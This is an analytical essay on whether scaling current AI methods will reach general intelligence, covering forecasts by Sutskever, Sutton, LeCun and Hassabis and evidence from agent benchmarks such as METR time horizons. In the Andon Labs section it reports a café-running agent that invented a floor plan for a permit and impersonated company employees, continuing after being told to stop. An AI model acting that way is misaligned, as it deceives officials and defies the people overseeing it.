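Games make a cleaner comparison because players have ratings. A November 2025 forum essay, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, uses AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay deliberately overestimates human practice at 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which adds up to 23 years of continuous play. AlphaStar still needed about 2,600 times as much.

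But AlphaStar had trained only on StarCraft, while a human beginner already knows what an army is and why one might build a wall. A language model also starts a new task with prior knowledge, so its disadvantage against a human depends heavily on what pretraining covered. DeepSeek needed only a few thousand examples to make its model's reasoning readable, while Sun and colleagues' small model made some 350,000 attempts at puzzles in an invented programming language before its success rate rose sharply. These 2025 results don't give a single value of $k$ for language models, and there probably isn't one.

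### Whether pretraining resembles a childhood or evolution

People who dispute the comparison usually argue that it omits something on the human side, such as sensory input. LeCun has often pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about 115 terabytes. DeepSeek's training text, at four bytes per token, comes to about 59 terabytes, so by this measure the child has had more data than the model.

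Most of those 115 terabytes are repetitive, since one second of a living room looks much like the next. Children born blind learn to talk and reason without this visual data. Vision can't explain much of how people learn algebra, though it may explain why they understand the physical world so well.

The other candidate is evolution. In *Ilya Sutskever*, the interview he released on 25 November 2025, Patel asked whether pretraining corresponds to a person's first 15 or 18 years or to the 3 billion years of evolution before them. The answer greatly changes the size of the handicap. If pretraining corresponds to childhood, the ratio of 56,000 is roughly the right one to use. If it corresponds to evolution, human learning should be compared with what a model does after pretraining, when a few thousand examples, or a few in the context, can be enough.

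Sutskever saw similarities with both but thought neither comparison very good. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Evolution probably explains a lot about sight, hearing and movement. Sutskever remembered being excited about cars at five and thought his ability to recognise them was already good enough for driving, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours isn't starting from nothing.

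He didn't think evolution explained how people learn language, mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared people for them in detail. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argued, they may have "better machine learning, period".

Some arithmetic supports him. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits each it holds at most 775 megabytes, compared with the model's 59 terabytes of text. Evolution could have passed on a very good rule for learning, since a rule can be short, but not anything like an encyclopedia. Treating pretraining as evolution makes the handicap look smaller, but evolution may still have found a rule that AI researchers haven't.

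Sutskever also mentioned the possibility that human neurons do more computation than people think. If so, the brain's advantage might come partly from computing power, and matching it could be harder than finding a better rule.

### Sutskever's three periods

Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and then another age of research, all "plus or minus" a few years. During the age of scaling, companies could reliably get a better model by putting more data and compute into a larger network, which was a much safer investment than asking researchers to find new ideas. He said the result was more companies than ideas.

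He expected another hundredfold increase in scale, about the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, to make a difference but not to transform everything. He described the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning as a change from one type of scaling to another, so reasoning models would belong to the period he thought was ending. Someone who counts them as a new paradigm would date the end of that period to 2024 instead.

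His evidence was that models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. A coding model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded, or developers might take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on when choosing what to train on, which would raise scores faster than general skill.

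He explained the second possibility by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were an even more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations.

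Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate. This is the weakest part of the argument, because "it" may mean a childhood of broad learning, and pretraining is supposed to supply the equivalent. The comparison also understates how often learning transfers between subjects. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained only on mathematics also got much better at programming.

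Neither explanation would by itself require a new paradigm. Developers who had chosen tasks too narrowly could choose more varied ones, and many were already trying to. Sutskever also made the stronger claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" whatever they practise, meaning that they do much worse in situations their training did not cover. He thought this problem was fundamental, and that a good solution would also help make AI systems reliably share human values.

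### What a value function would add

Sutskever would discuss only one possible improvement in detail, the *value function*. This is an estimate, made partway through a task, of how well the task is going. Early reasoning models got a training signal only from the finished answer, and that one mark applied to every step. A value function can supply a signal much earlier:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

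Here $V(s)$ is the estimated chance of success from situation $s$, and $\delta_t$ is the change after step $t$. Suppose a model starts a proof by induction when its estimated chance is 40%. A thousand tokens later it is clear that induction won't work, and the estimate drops to 10%. Training can apply the change of −0.3 to the decision to try induction without waiting to see whether the model finds another proof. Sutskever compared this to losing a piece in chess, where a player can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

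A network has to learn these estimates from the results of earlier attempts. Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had found this hard for long reasoning, where a wrong idea may still lead to the right one. Sutskever replied that the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and that he fully expected value functions to become useful.

He suspected that people's emotions play a similar role. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Evolution may have built in part of the human value function, which would help explain how a learner driver knows without a teacher that a turn went badly. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence, and the damage may have impaired more than emotion.

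Value functions also give poor support to a claim that AI needs a new paradigm. Reinforcement learning has used them for decades, and PPO, which DeepSeek replaced to save memory, trains one. Sutskever himself said that anything a model can learn with a value function it can learn without one, "just more slowly". If value functions were all that was missing, current methods would suffice in principle.

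The rest of Sutskever's case depends on a "machine learning principle" that he had many opinions about but wouldn't describe, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach from its rivals. He may be right, and few people have better experience to judge from, but outsiders can't assess the principle because he hasn't disclosed it.

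### A low estimate with a fairly short date

Sutskever said that what people were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", and that it would keep improving but would not be "it". His remarks imply a low probability that current methods would suffice, though he didn't give a figure. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. In 2023, Bengio had given the same range for human-level AI.

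That forecast belongs almost entirely in the second term of the identity given earlier, the chance of success if current methods fall short. Sutskever thought this chance was high because testing a new idea takes much less compute than building the best product with it. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began modern deep learning, trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. If he is right, companies have more than enough computers to find the missing principle but too few ideas.

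His target also differed from the usual one. He argued that a person is not an AGI, because nobody starts a job with all the knowledge it requires. His target was something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little and can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. A language model that did most office work competently but learned slowly could meet many definitions of AGI without meeting this target.

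Many people thought the interview meant that progress was about to stop. Three days later, Sutskever wrote on X that scaling the current technology would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. He did retreat a little on the pace of progress, since in the interview he had spoken of methods petering out and accepted Patel's phrase "stalling out". But he repeated what he had said there about whether the methods would suffice. Readers who lowered a forecast for 2027 because of the interview should have mostly reversed that change after the post, but they had no reason to change their estimate of whether current methods suffice.

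### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods that make good use of more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that language models are both a good and a bad example of this, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from what people have written, and the internet is finite.

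He called the common remedy, synthetic data, "a big mistake" because of what he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. Any agent must therefore use rough approximations suited to the part of the world it is in, and revise them when it moves. A simulator is a small program that leaves out nearly all of the world's complexity.

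Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone that navigates by echoes, he said, a company would first need experts to build the right simulation. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers kept comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and he wanted the agent to do that itself. His answer is fair for today's companies, but an AI that could write and repair simulators would also remove the need for those engineers, possibly without any new way of learning, at least for things that computers can simulate well.

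Sutton and Javed propose changing the training algorithm. Each weight would have its own step size, which limits how much one example can change that weight, and the system would learn the step sizes along with the weights. Most step sizes would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge. Their algorithm also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training starts with varied random weights and gradually loses that variety.

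Javed doesn't think anyone could add these algorithms to an existing model, so a developer would have to train a new one from scratch. He thinks large companies won't try this because early results would probably be worse than current products. The proposal would replace every trained model and the way models learn but keep neural networks, and Javed was willing to call the result a new foundation model. Sutton thinks true intelligence is within reach, but he didn't give a probability for that or for the present approach getting there first.

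Patel had interviewed Sutton in September 2025 and then published a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode is one token long. The mathematics mostly bears him out. If a model earns a reward of 1 for producing the token that the person wrote, and gives that token probability $p$, then the two methods adjust the weights according to

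$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla \log p$$

The first is reinforcement learning and the second is pretraining. For any one token, both change the model in the same direction, but pretraining changes it more when the model had given the right token a low probability. The reward in this example comes from agreeing with a writer, whereas Sutton wants agents to learn from what happens when they act.

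Patel also compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a useful way to get started. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors on Sutton's principles. He gave no probability that language models would get there first, but his expectation implies one above 50%.

### LeCun and world models

Sutton said that nobody had built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari, so the claim needs Javed's qualification that the system must also discover its own abstractions. LeCun puts the same ability at the centre of his approach.

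A *world model* predicts what will happen if an agent takes a certain action. If $s_t$ is the situation now and $a_t$ the action, it computes

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

and can feed each prediction back in to imagine a whole sequence. The agent then picks the sequence whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. This could make learning far more sample-efficient, because mistakes in the imagination cost nothing. A new driver doesn't have to go off a cliff to learn to avoid cliffs.

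LeCun argues that text describes too little of the world to teach a model how it works, and that predicting video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf moves in the wind. He wants a network to predict an abstract summary of the next situation that omits those details. The system would still use deep learning, but a language model would no longer be its core, and language would be one part of it. He states his conclusion about language models without hedging or giving a probability.

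Hassabis agrees with much of this argument but rejects its conclusion. He told Kantrowitz that a video generator that gets liquids and objects roughly right must have learned some intuitive physics, and that long-term planning will need world models. But Google DeepMind builds its world models on top of Gemini, its large language model, which learned from images and video as well as text from the start. According to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), he doubted in June 2026 that models that improve themselves through text and code alone would reach AGI. Someone who regards adding video as an ordinary improvement could accept this and still think current methods will probably suffice for AGI.

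### Hassabis's even odds

Hassabis also disagreed with Sutskever's account of the field's history. He told Bloomberg in January 2026 that "we never left the age of research", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He describes Google DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and John D. Cook quotes him as betting that AGI will need both. An even split is sensible for a company that can't tell which will work, so it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks each is to succeed.

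In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, from April 2026, Hassabis said that continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and consistency were unsolved, and that AGI would need all of them. He thought it "about 50-50" whether existing techniques might scale up to these with incremental innovation or whether one or two big ideas were still missing. No other laboratory head has come closer to giving a sufficiency estimate on the broad reading. He couldn't imagine current methods turning out to be a dead end, so even if they fall short, he expects the missing ideas to add to the language model rather than replace it.

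| When | What Hassabis said about the date of AGI | What he said about missing ideas |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | No date in the report | Scaled-up current systems "could be the entirety" of AGI, but he suspected one or two more breakthroughs |
| January 2026 | 50% by 2030 in one interview, five to ten years in another | 50/50 that transformers alone are enough; fewer than five breakthroughs needed |
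| April 2026 | Around 2030 | About 50-50 that one or two big ideas are missing |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | Text and code alone are not enough |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | No new figure |

The December remarks come from Business Insider, and the June and October dates from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Hassabis's estimates of whether more breakthroughs are needed stayed close to even throughout, though he told Kantrowitz that, if pushed, he would lean towards needing more.

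His dates moved less than the headlines suggest. In January 2025 he said three to five years, meaning 2028 to 2030. Two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, which is within the earlier range. He was more cautious in between, though, and Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'It's Soon'* that news outlets disagree about how his forecast changed.

His two 50% figures from January 2026 can be combined. If current methods have a 50% chance of sufficing and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, then by the identity

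$$0.5 = 0.5x + 0.5y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x + y = 1$$

where $x$ is the chance of AGI by 2030 if the methods suffice and $y$ the chance if they don't. He might think, for example, that these are 70% and 30%. Suppose that by October he had raised the overall chance to 80% (an invented figure) without changing his view of the methods. Then $x + y$ would be 1.6, and since $x$ can't exceed 1, $y$ would have to be at least 60%. Anyone who combines even odds on a missing idea with great confidence in a date only a few years away must expect somebody to find that idea very soon.

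### Whether abundant data can make up for slow learning

Current methods may suffice for general AI even though people learn from fewer examples. A slow learner can still become good with enough practice, and computers can get far more practice than people. Waymo's cars, for example, have driven 200 million miles, about 130,000 times the 1,500 that a Florida learner covers in 50 hours at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system probably didn't need all those miles, but it clearly learned inefficiently, and it still carries passengers without a driver.

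The inference needs another premise, that some necessary kind of work provides too few examples. If $N$ is the number of examples that developers can obtain, the method works for a given job when

$$k \, n_p \leq N$$

The table uses invented numbers for what a person needs, with AlphaStar's handicap rounded to 2,500.

| Work | Examples a person needs | Examples needed at $k$ = 2,500 | Examples needed at $k$ = 25 | Likely supply |
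|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 25,000 | Practically unlimited, because a program can check new attempts |
| Tax returns | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 25,000 | Large but private |
| Psychotherapy sessions | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 25,000 | Very few recordings |
| Negotiating company mergers | 20 | 50,000 | 500 | Very few full records |

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives psychotherapy, closed-door negotiation and factory work with obscure tools as examples of work for which data is scarce. The argument is strong if the handicap is 2,500-fold but much weaker if it is 25-fold. Better algorithms could shrink the handicap, but it is unclear how quickly. A threefold improvement each year would remove a 2,500-fold handicap in about seven years. But Todd reported that rate for how efficiently algorithms use compute, and their use of data may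 improve at a different rate.

Deployment also creates data. By the essay's own estimate, about a billion people use language models, and some of them discuss their troubles, so conversations of that kind are no longer scarce. Developers mostly lack a reliable way to learn which conversations helped, the same problem that made it hard to train models on other messy tasks.

The essay goes further and gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance by the end of 2032. Some of its evidence has not held up. It says that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Two months later, Hassabis told Kantrowitz it was good that AI was solving Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though he thought this was far from true invention. The essay also cites Ord's calculation that much more reinforcement learning would take a million data centres. That calculation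 seems to depend on the slope that Epoch AI disputes.

Even without those problems, the figure would be hard to defend. It requires near-certainty both that current methods will fail and that nobody will find better ones by 2032, yet the essay says nobody knows when the remaining research problems will be solved. Someone who has no idea when a discovery will come should give it more than a one-in-a-thousand chance over seven years.

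The essay's best argument is about work that changes, because a new situation offers few examples to learn from, however much data developers collected beforehand. StarCraft players reportedly learned AlphaStar's habits by playing it repeatedly and then began to beat it, while its weights stayed fixed. A tax adviser also has few examples when a new law takes effect. A language model can read the law and apply it through in-context learning without any examples, so the important measurement is how well models learn from material in their context. They do this well when the material resembles what they already know. Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra textbooks, which has not been performed, would test how well they learn material that is unlike what they know.

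Hassabis has proposed a similar test. As Kanchwala describes it, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence against Sutskever's claim that models generalise too poorly. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might have had too little training text. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for pretraining, although Einstein had read much less than what survives.

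## Unreliable AI agents in 2025 and what their improvement in 2026 showed

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AI agents "just don't work" and would take about a decade to fix. Two months later, he felt left behind as a programmer because of coding agents. As far as outsiders could tell, no one had added the capabilities he had called missing, and the agents had mainly become less likely to make mistakes. This improvement is good evidence that current methods can produce agents that finish long programming projects. It is weaker evidence about work with unclear goals, such as running a café, which agents still did badly in mid-2026.

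### Two explanations of agent failure

An agent does a long job as a chain of small steps, such as reading a file, changing some code and running a test. It may fail because it makes too many mistakes per step, the problem that Todd saw in models before 2024. If each step succeeds with probability $s$ and one mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P = s^n$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
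|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do jobs ten times as long at the same success rate. If agents fail at long jobs because they have more chances to make mistakes, they should be able to finish steadily longer jobs as models of the same kind improve, and an agent that fails a task should often succeed if it tries again.

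The rival explanation is that agents lack some ability that long jobs require, such as learning as they go or setting their own priorities. In that case, agents' progress on short tasks should stop improving their performance on long ones, and they should keep failing the same tasks until someone adds the missing ability.

The two explanations overlap, because an agent can still finish a task after a mistake if it notices and fixes it. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them is as reliable as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% and fixes none. Checking one's own work is an ability, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned it through reinforcement learning. So a missing ability lowers the estimated chance that current methods suffice for general AI only if those methods can't produce it.

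### Ord's constant failure rate

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how well agents do on longer tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Skilled contractors attempt most tasks first, and METR averages their successful times to get each task's length. It then fits a curve to an agent's results to find its 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

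Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of METR's early results, which came from 170 tasks. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

so $h$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to get two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

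The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

$$T_p = h \, \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80% and 51 seconds at 99%. METR measured 15 minutes at 80%, fairly close to the prediction. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they had until then, agents would become 99% reliable at tasks of a given length about four years after they became 50% reliable.

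People didn't fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have had a 0.4% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. (Instead of 0.4%, Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, though he noted that a mixture of more and less able people would produce a similar curve.

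He withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

in which $\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ shows whether the failure rate falls ($k < 1$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises ($k > 1$) as tasks get longer. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, every model had a $k$ below 1, usually around 0.6, and people had one of about 0.37. But METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and the choice makes a large difference at high reliability. The table applies each curve to an invented agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

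| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds | 0.1% |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 30 minutes | 1 minute 13 seconds | 9% |
| Hamilton's curve with $k = 0.6$ | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 6% |

The curves roughly agree near the middle, where METR has the most evidence, and disagree at the ends. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs at least that level of reliability. An employer could learn little from a 50% horizon about how long it would take to replace staff outright.

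### Tasks that fail every time

None of these curves can show what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have one of 30 minutes. The average success rate would be 59% on one-hour tasks, 47% on two-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a success rate of 59% at one hour would drop to 35% at two hours and 12% at four. The failure rate in the mixed set therefore seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within every task, because most attempts at the hard tasks fail early and those that remain are mostly at easy tasks.

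Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are always compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated attempts provide more information, and for the five leading models in METR's older data they are evidence against a steady or falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work.

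The repeated attempts are more useful for understanding why agents fail. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts, an agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. For example, according to METR's page, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

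If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. GPT-5 also succeeded on about half of its attempts, but six attempts would solve only about 66% of these tasks. Random slips therefore explain only part of its unreliability. On the tasks it never solved, GPT-5 lacked something, perhaps knowledge, a skill or a sensible plan.

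This result suggests that GPT-5 lacked some ability, but current methods may be able to supply it. Within a year, leading models had 50% time horizons of 12 hours or more, so they must have been solving many tasks of the kind GPT-5 always failed.

### What agents could do in 2025

METR's tasks made agents look more capable than they were, because the tasks came with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR (2025) also gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't easily use, because it lacked adequate tests, had formatting problems or was poorly written. A colleague reviewing much of this code would have sent it back, even though it would have passed an automatic test.

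The Remote Labor Index came closer to paid work by using real projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark includes only projects whose results people can judge by eye, so it contains an unusual amount of multimedia work. The low score partly reflects this mix, because language models were always likely to do worse on 3D drawings than on memos.

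Vending-Bench 2 tests a whole job in simulation. A model receives $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. In mid-2025, models finished with about $1,000, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. In the AI Village, models work on real projects such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that earlier models forgot what they were doing and could not accomplish anything until people intervened.

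### Karpathy's decade and his reversal

Karpathy gave his forecast in an interview with Patel. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes his description of an agent as something like an employee or intern. Karpathy said companies didn't use agents this way because agents lacked intelligence, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He expected solving these problems to take about a decade, but didn't say whether it would require a new paradigm.

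He also said that agents were good at standard code of the kind found all over the internet, but had been no help with nanochat, a project he had written in his own way. They kept misreading his code as if it followed the usual conventions. This problem resembles Sutskever's criticism that models generalise poorly, and making each step more reliable wouldn't obviously fix it.

Willison objected that coding agents running tools in a loop were already very good. He and Karpathy were mostly using "agent" for different things.

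Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and over the next month tens of thousands of programmers reported that agents had become good enough to trust with substantial projects. Some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built from one short instruction, working alone for 10 or 20 hours. Karpathy wrote that programmers had received a "powerful alien tool". In January, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 as an inflection point, where an incremental improvement had suddenly made much harder coding problems solvable.

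Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was surprised by the change because he saw no progress on any of the supposed obstacles, such as continual learning and world models. The best explanation he had heard was that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again. More data and compute had made the models smarter, until they made so few errors at each step that delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself. Companies had also made reinforcement learning for coding agents their top priority. "No progress" may be a little strong, since agents that keep notes have a crude form of memory, but nobody had solved these problems.

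Steady improvement in agents can produce a sudden change of opinion about them. Suppose a project takes a programmer 10 hours, or an agent 200 steps. Writing the instructions and checking the result take the programmer 4 hours, and if the agent fails, the programmer must still do the whole project. At 99.5% success per step, the agent finishes 37% of such projects, and using it takes the programmer 10.3 hours on average, slightly longer than working without it. At 99.8%, it finishes 67%, and the average drops to 7.3 hours. An increase of only 0.3 percentage points in success per step thus turns a small loss of time into a saving of more than a quarter.

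There was also some evidence, though from only two data points, that larger models still brought useful gains after the pretraining slowdown of late 2024. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos represented six months' worth of progress in three months. People outside the company believed the model had about five times as many parameters as its predecessors, and Wiblin attributes the jump to a larger pretraining run. Progress returned to the earlier rate over the next two months.

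### How much the coding results refute

Coding agents disproved the strongest version of the missing-capability claim, which held that agents would not do useful long tasks of any kind without continual learning or some other major advance. Karpathy's reversal matters because he is an expert programmer who had tried agents on his own work and said in detail why they failed.

But in October he was talking about an artificial employee, and in December about programming. He could have believed both that coding agents were extraordinary and that a general-purpose employee was still many years away, so Wiblin may overstate the change by calling it a "complete reversal". The games and apps that people posted in December were also poor tests of his complaint about unusual code, because the internet has plenty of similar programs.

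METR's tasks can't settle the matter either, because they are self-contained and METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. Wiblin thinks an experienced employee might finish some of them in a tenth of the time. On those tasks, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would match a little over an hour of that employee's work. Most of the employee's advantage comes from what they have learned on the job, which is what continual learning would provide. METR made its test fair to agents by choosing tasks that need no background, but this largely removed the employee's advantage.

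How much a forecaster should revise their estimate depends on what they already expected of coding agents. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that current methods suffice for AGI. They also thought that agents capable of day-long coding projects by early 2026 were 60% likely if current methods suffice and 30% likely if they don't. Seeing such agents should raise their estimate to 67%. Another forecaster who started at 50% might have expected coding to be automated early in either case, because programs can check whether code works, and put those chances at 60% and 50%. Their estimate should rise only to about 55%.

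### Work outside programming in 2026

The improvement extended beyond code. OpenAI's GDPval contains computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI models, which may rate other models' answers more highly than people would, but less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers. However, these tasks are well defined, and a job also involves deciding which tasks to do.

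Agents did much worse when they had to make those decisions. By mid-2026 the best models were finishing Vending-Bench 2 with about $10,000, ten times as much as a year earlier but still about a sixth of what a good player might make. Wiblin says the models don't stop to work out how to maximise profit. Some newer models also scored lower because their developers had trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics, so the score partly measures ruthlessness. In one to two years, the AI Village's agents had raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. They no longer got completely lost, but they spent too much time planning and too little doing the work.

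Andon Labs put agents in charge of two real businesses. An agent called Mona ran a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband and ordered supplies. It sometimes missed the ordering deadline, leaving the café without coffee or food. It bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them, and invented a floor plan for a permit application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. After two months and $10,378 in sales, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

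An agent called Luna ran a shop in San Francisco. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna managed daily operations fairly well but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy.

The café's losses are weak evidence, since many new cafés run by people also lose money at first and Andon Labs had no human-run café for comparison. The kinds of mistakes are more informative. Missing a deadline could be a random slip, but neglecting strategy for three months looks like a consistent weakness. That weakness could still come from training, because a café takes months to produce one profit figure, and even then nobody knows which decision was responsible.

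Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests AI agents on 91 tasks from four multi-week office projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. An agent must search thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, which graders mark against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 did best overall but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

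The 3% figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because misses on individual criteria compound in the same way as errors per step. If a task had 30 criteria and an agent met each one independently 90% of the time, it would meet all 30 only 4% of the time, though a manager might still be quite pleased with the work. The 31 tasks on which every model scored poorly are better evidence of a real weakness. The Decoder reports that weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Better models had fixed the cruder errors first, as someone who expects ordinary improvement to continue would predict.

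### Whether the gap is closing

On the Remote Labor Index, the best score in 2025 was 2.5%, one of the year's weakest results for agents. The Center for AI Safety later tested newer models with better supporting software. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects to the required standard, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Fable 5 completed 15.8%, more than six times the 2025 best. Developers have released stronger models since. Someone who had argued from the 2025 score that agents couldn't do real freelance work should have become less confident, though Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects out of six.

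Wiblin says no existing test can show whether agents are improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, which he considers one of the most important open questions. Comparing GDPval with the Remote Labor Index illustrates the problem.

| Measure of improvement | GDPval, 40% to about 95% | Remote Labor Index, 2.5% to 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 55 | 13 |
| New rate divided by old rate | 2.4 | 6.3 |
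| New odds divided by old odds | 28 | 7 |

Agents improved more on the freelance projects by the second measure and less by the other two. None of the three measures is clearly the right one. The projects also aren't especially messy, because each comes with a client's brief. A better test would follow one kind of messy work for several years and record how much human help the agents needed.

Clean tasks were meanwhile becoming less useful for comparing the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that time horizons had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant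 to AI research were getting harder to measure.

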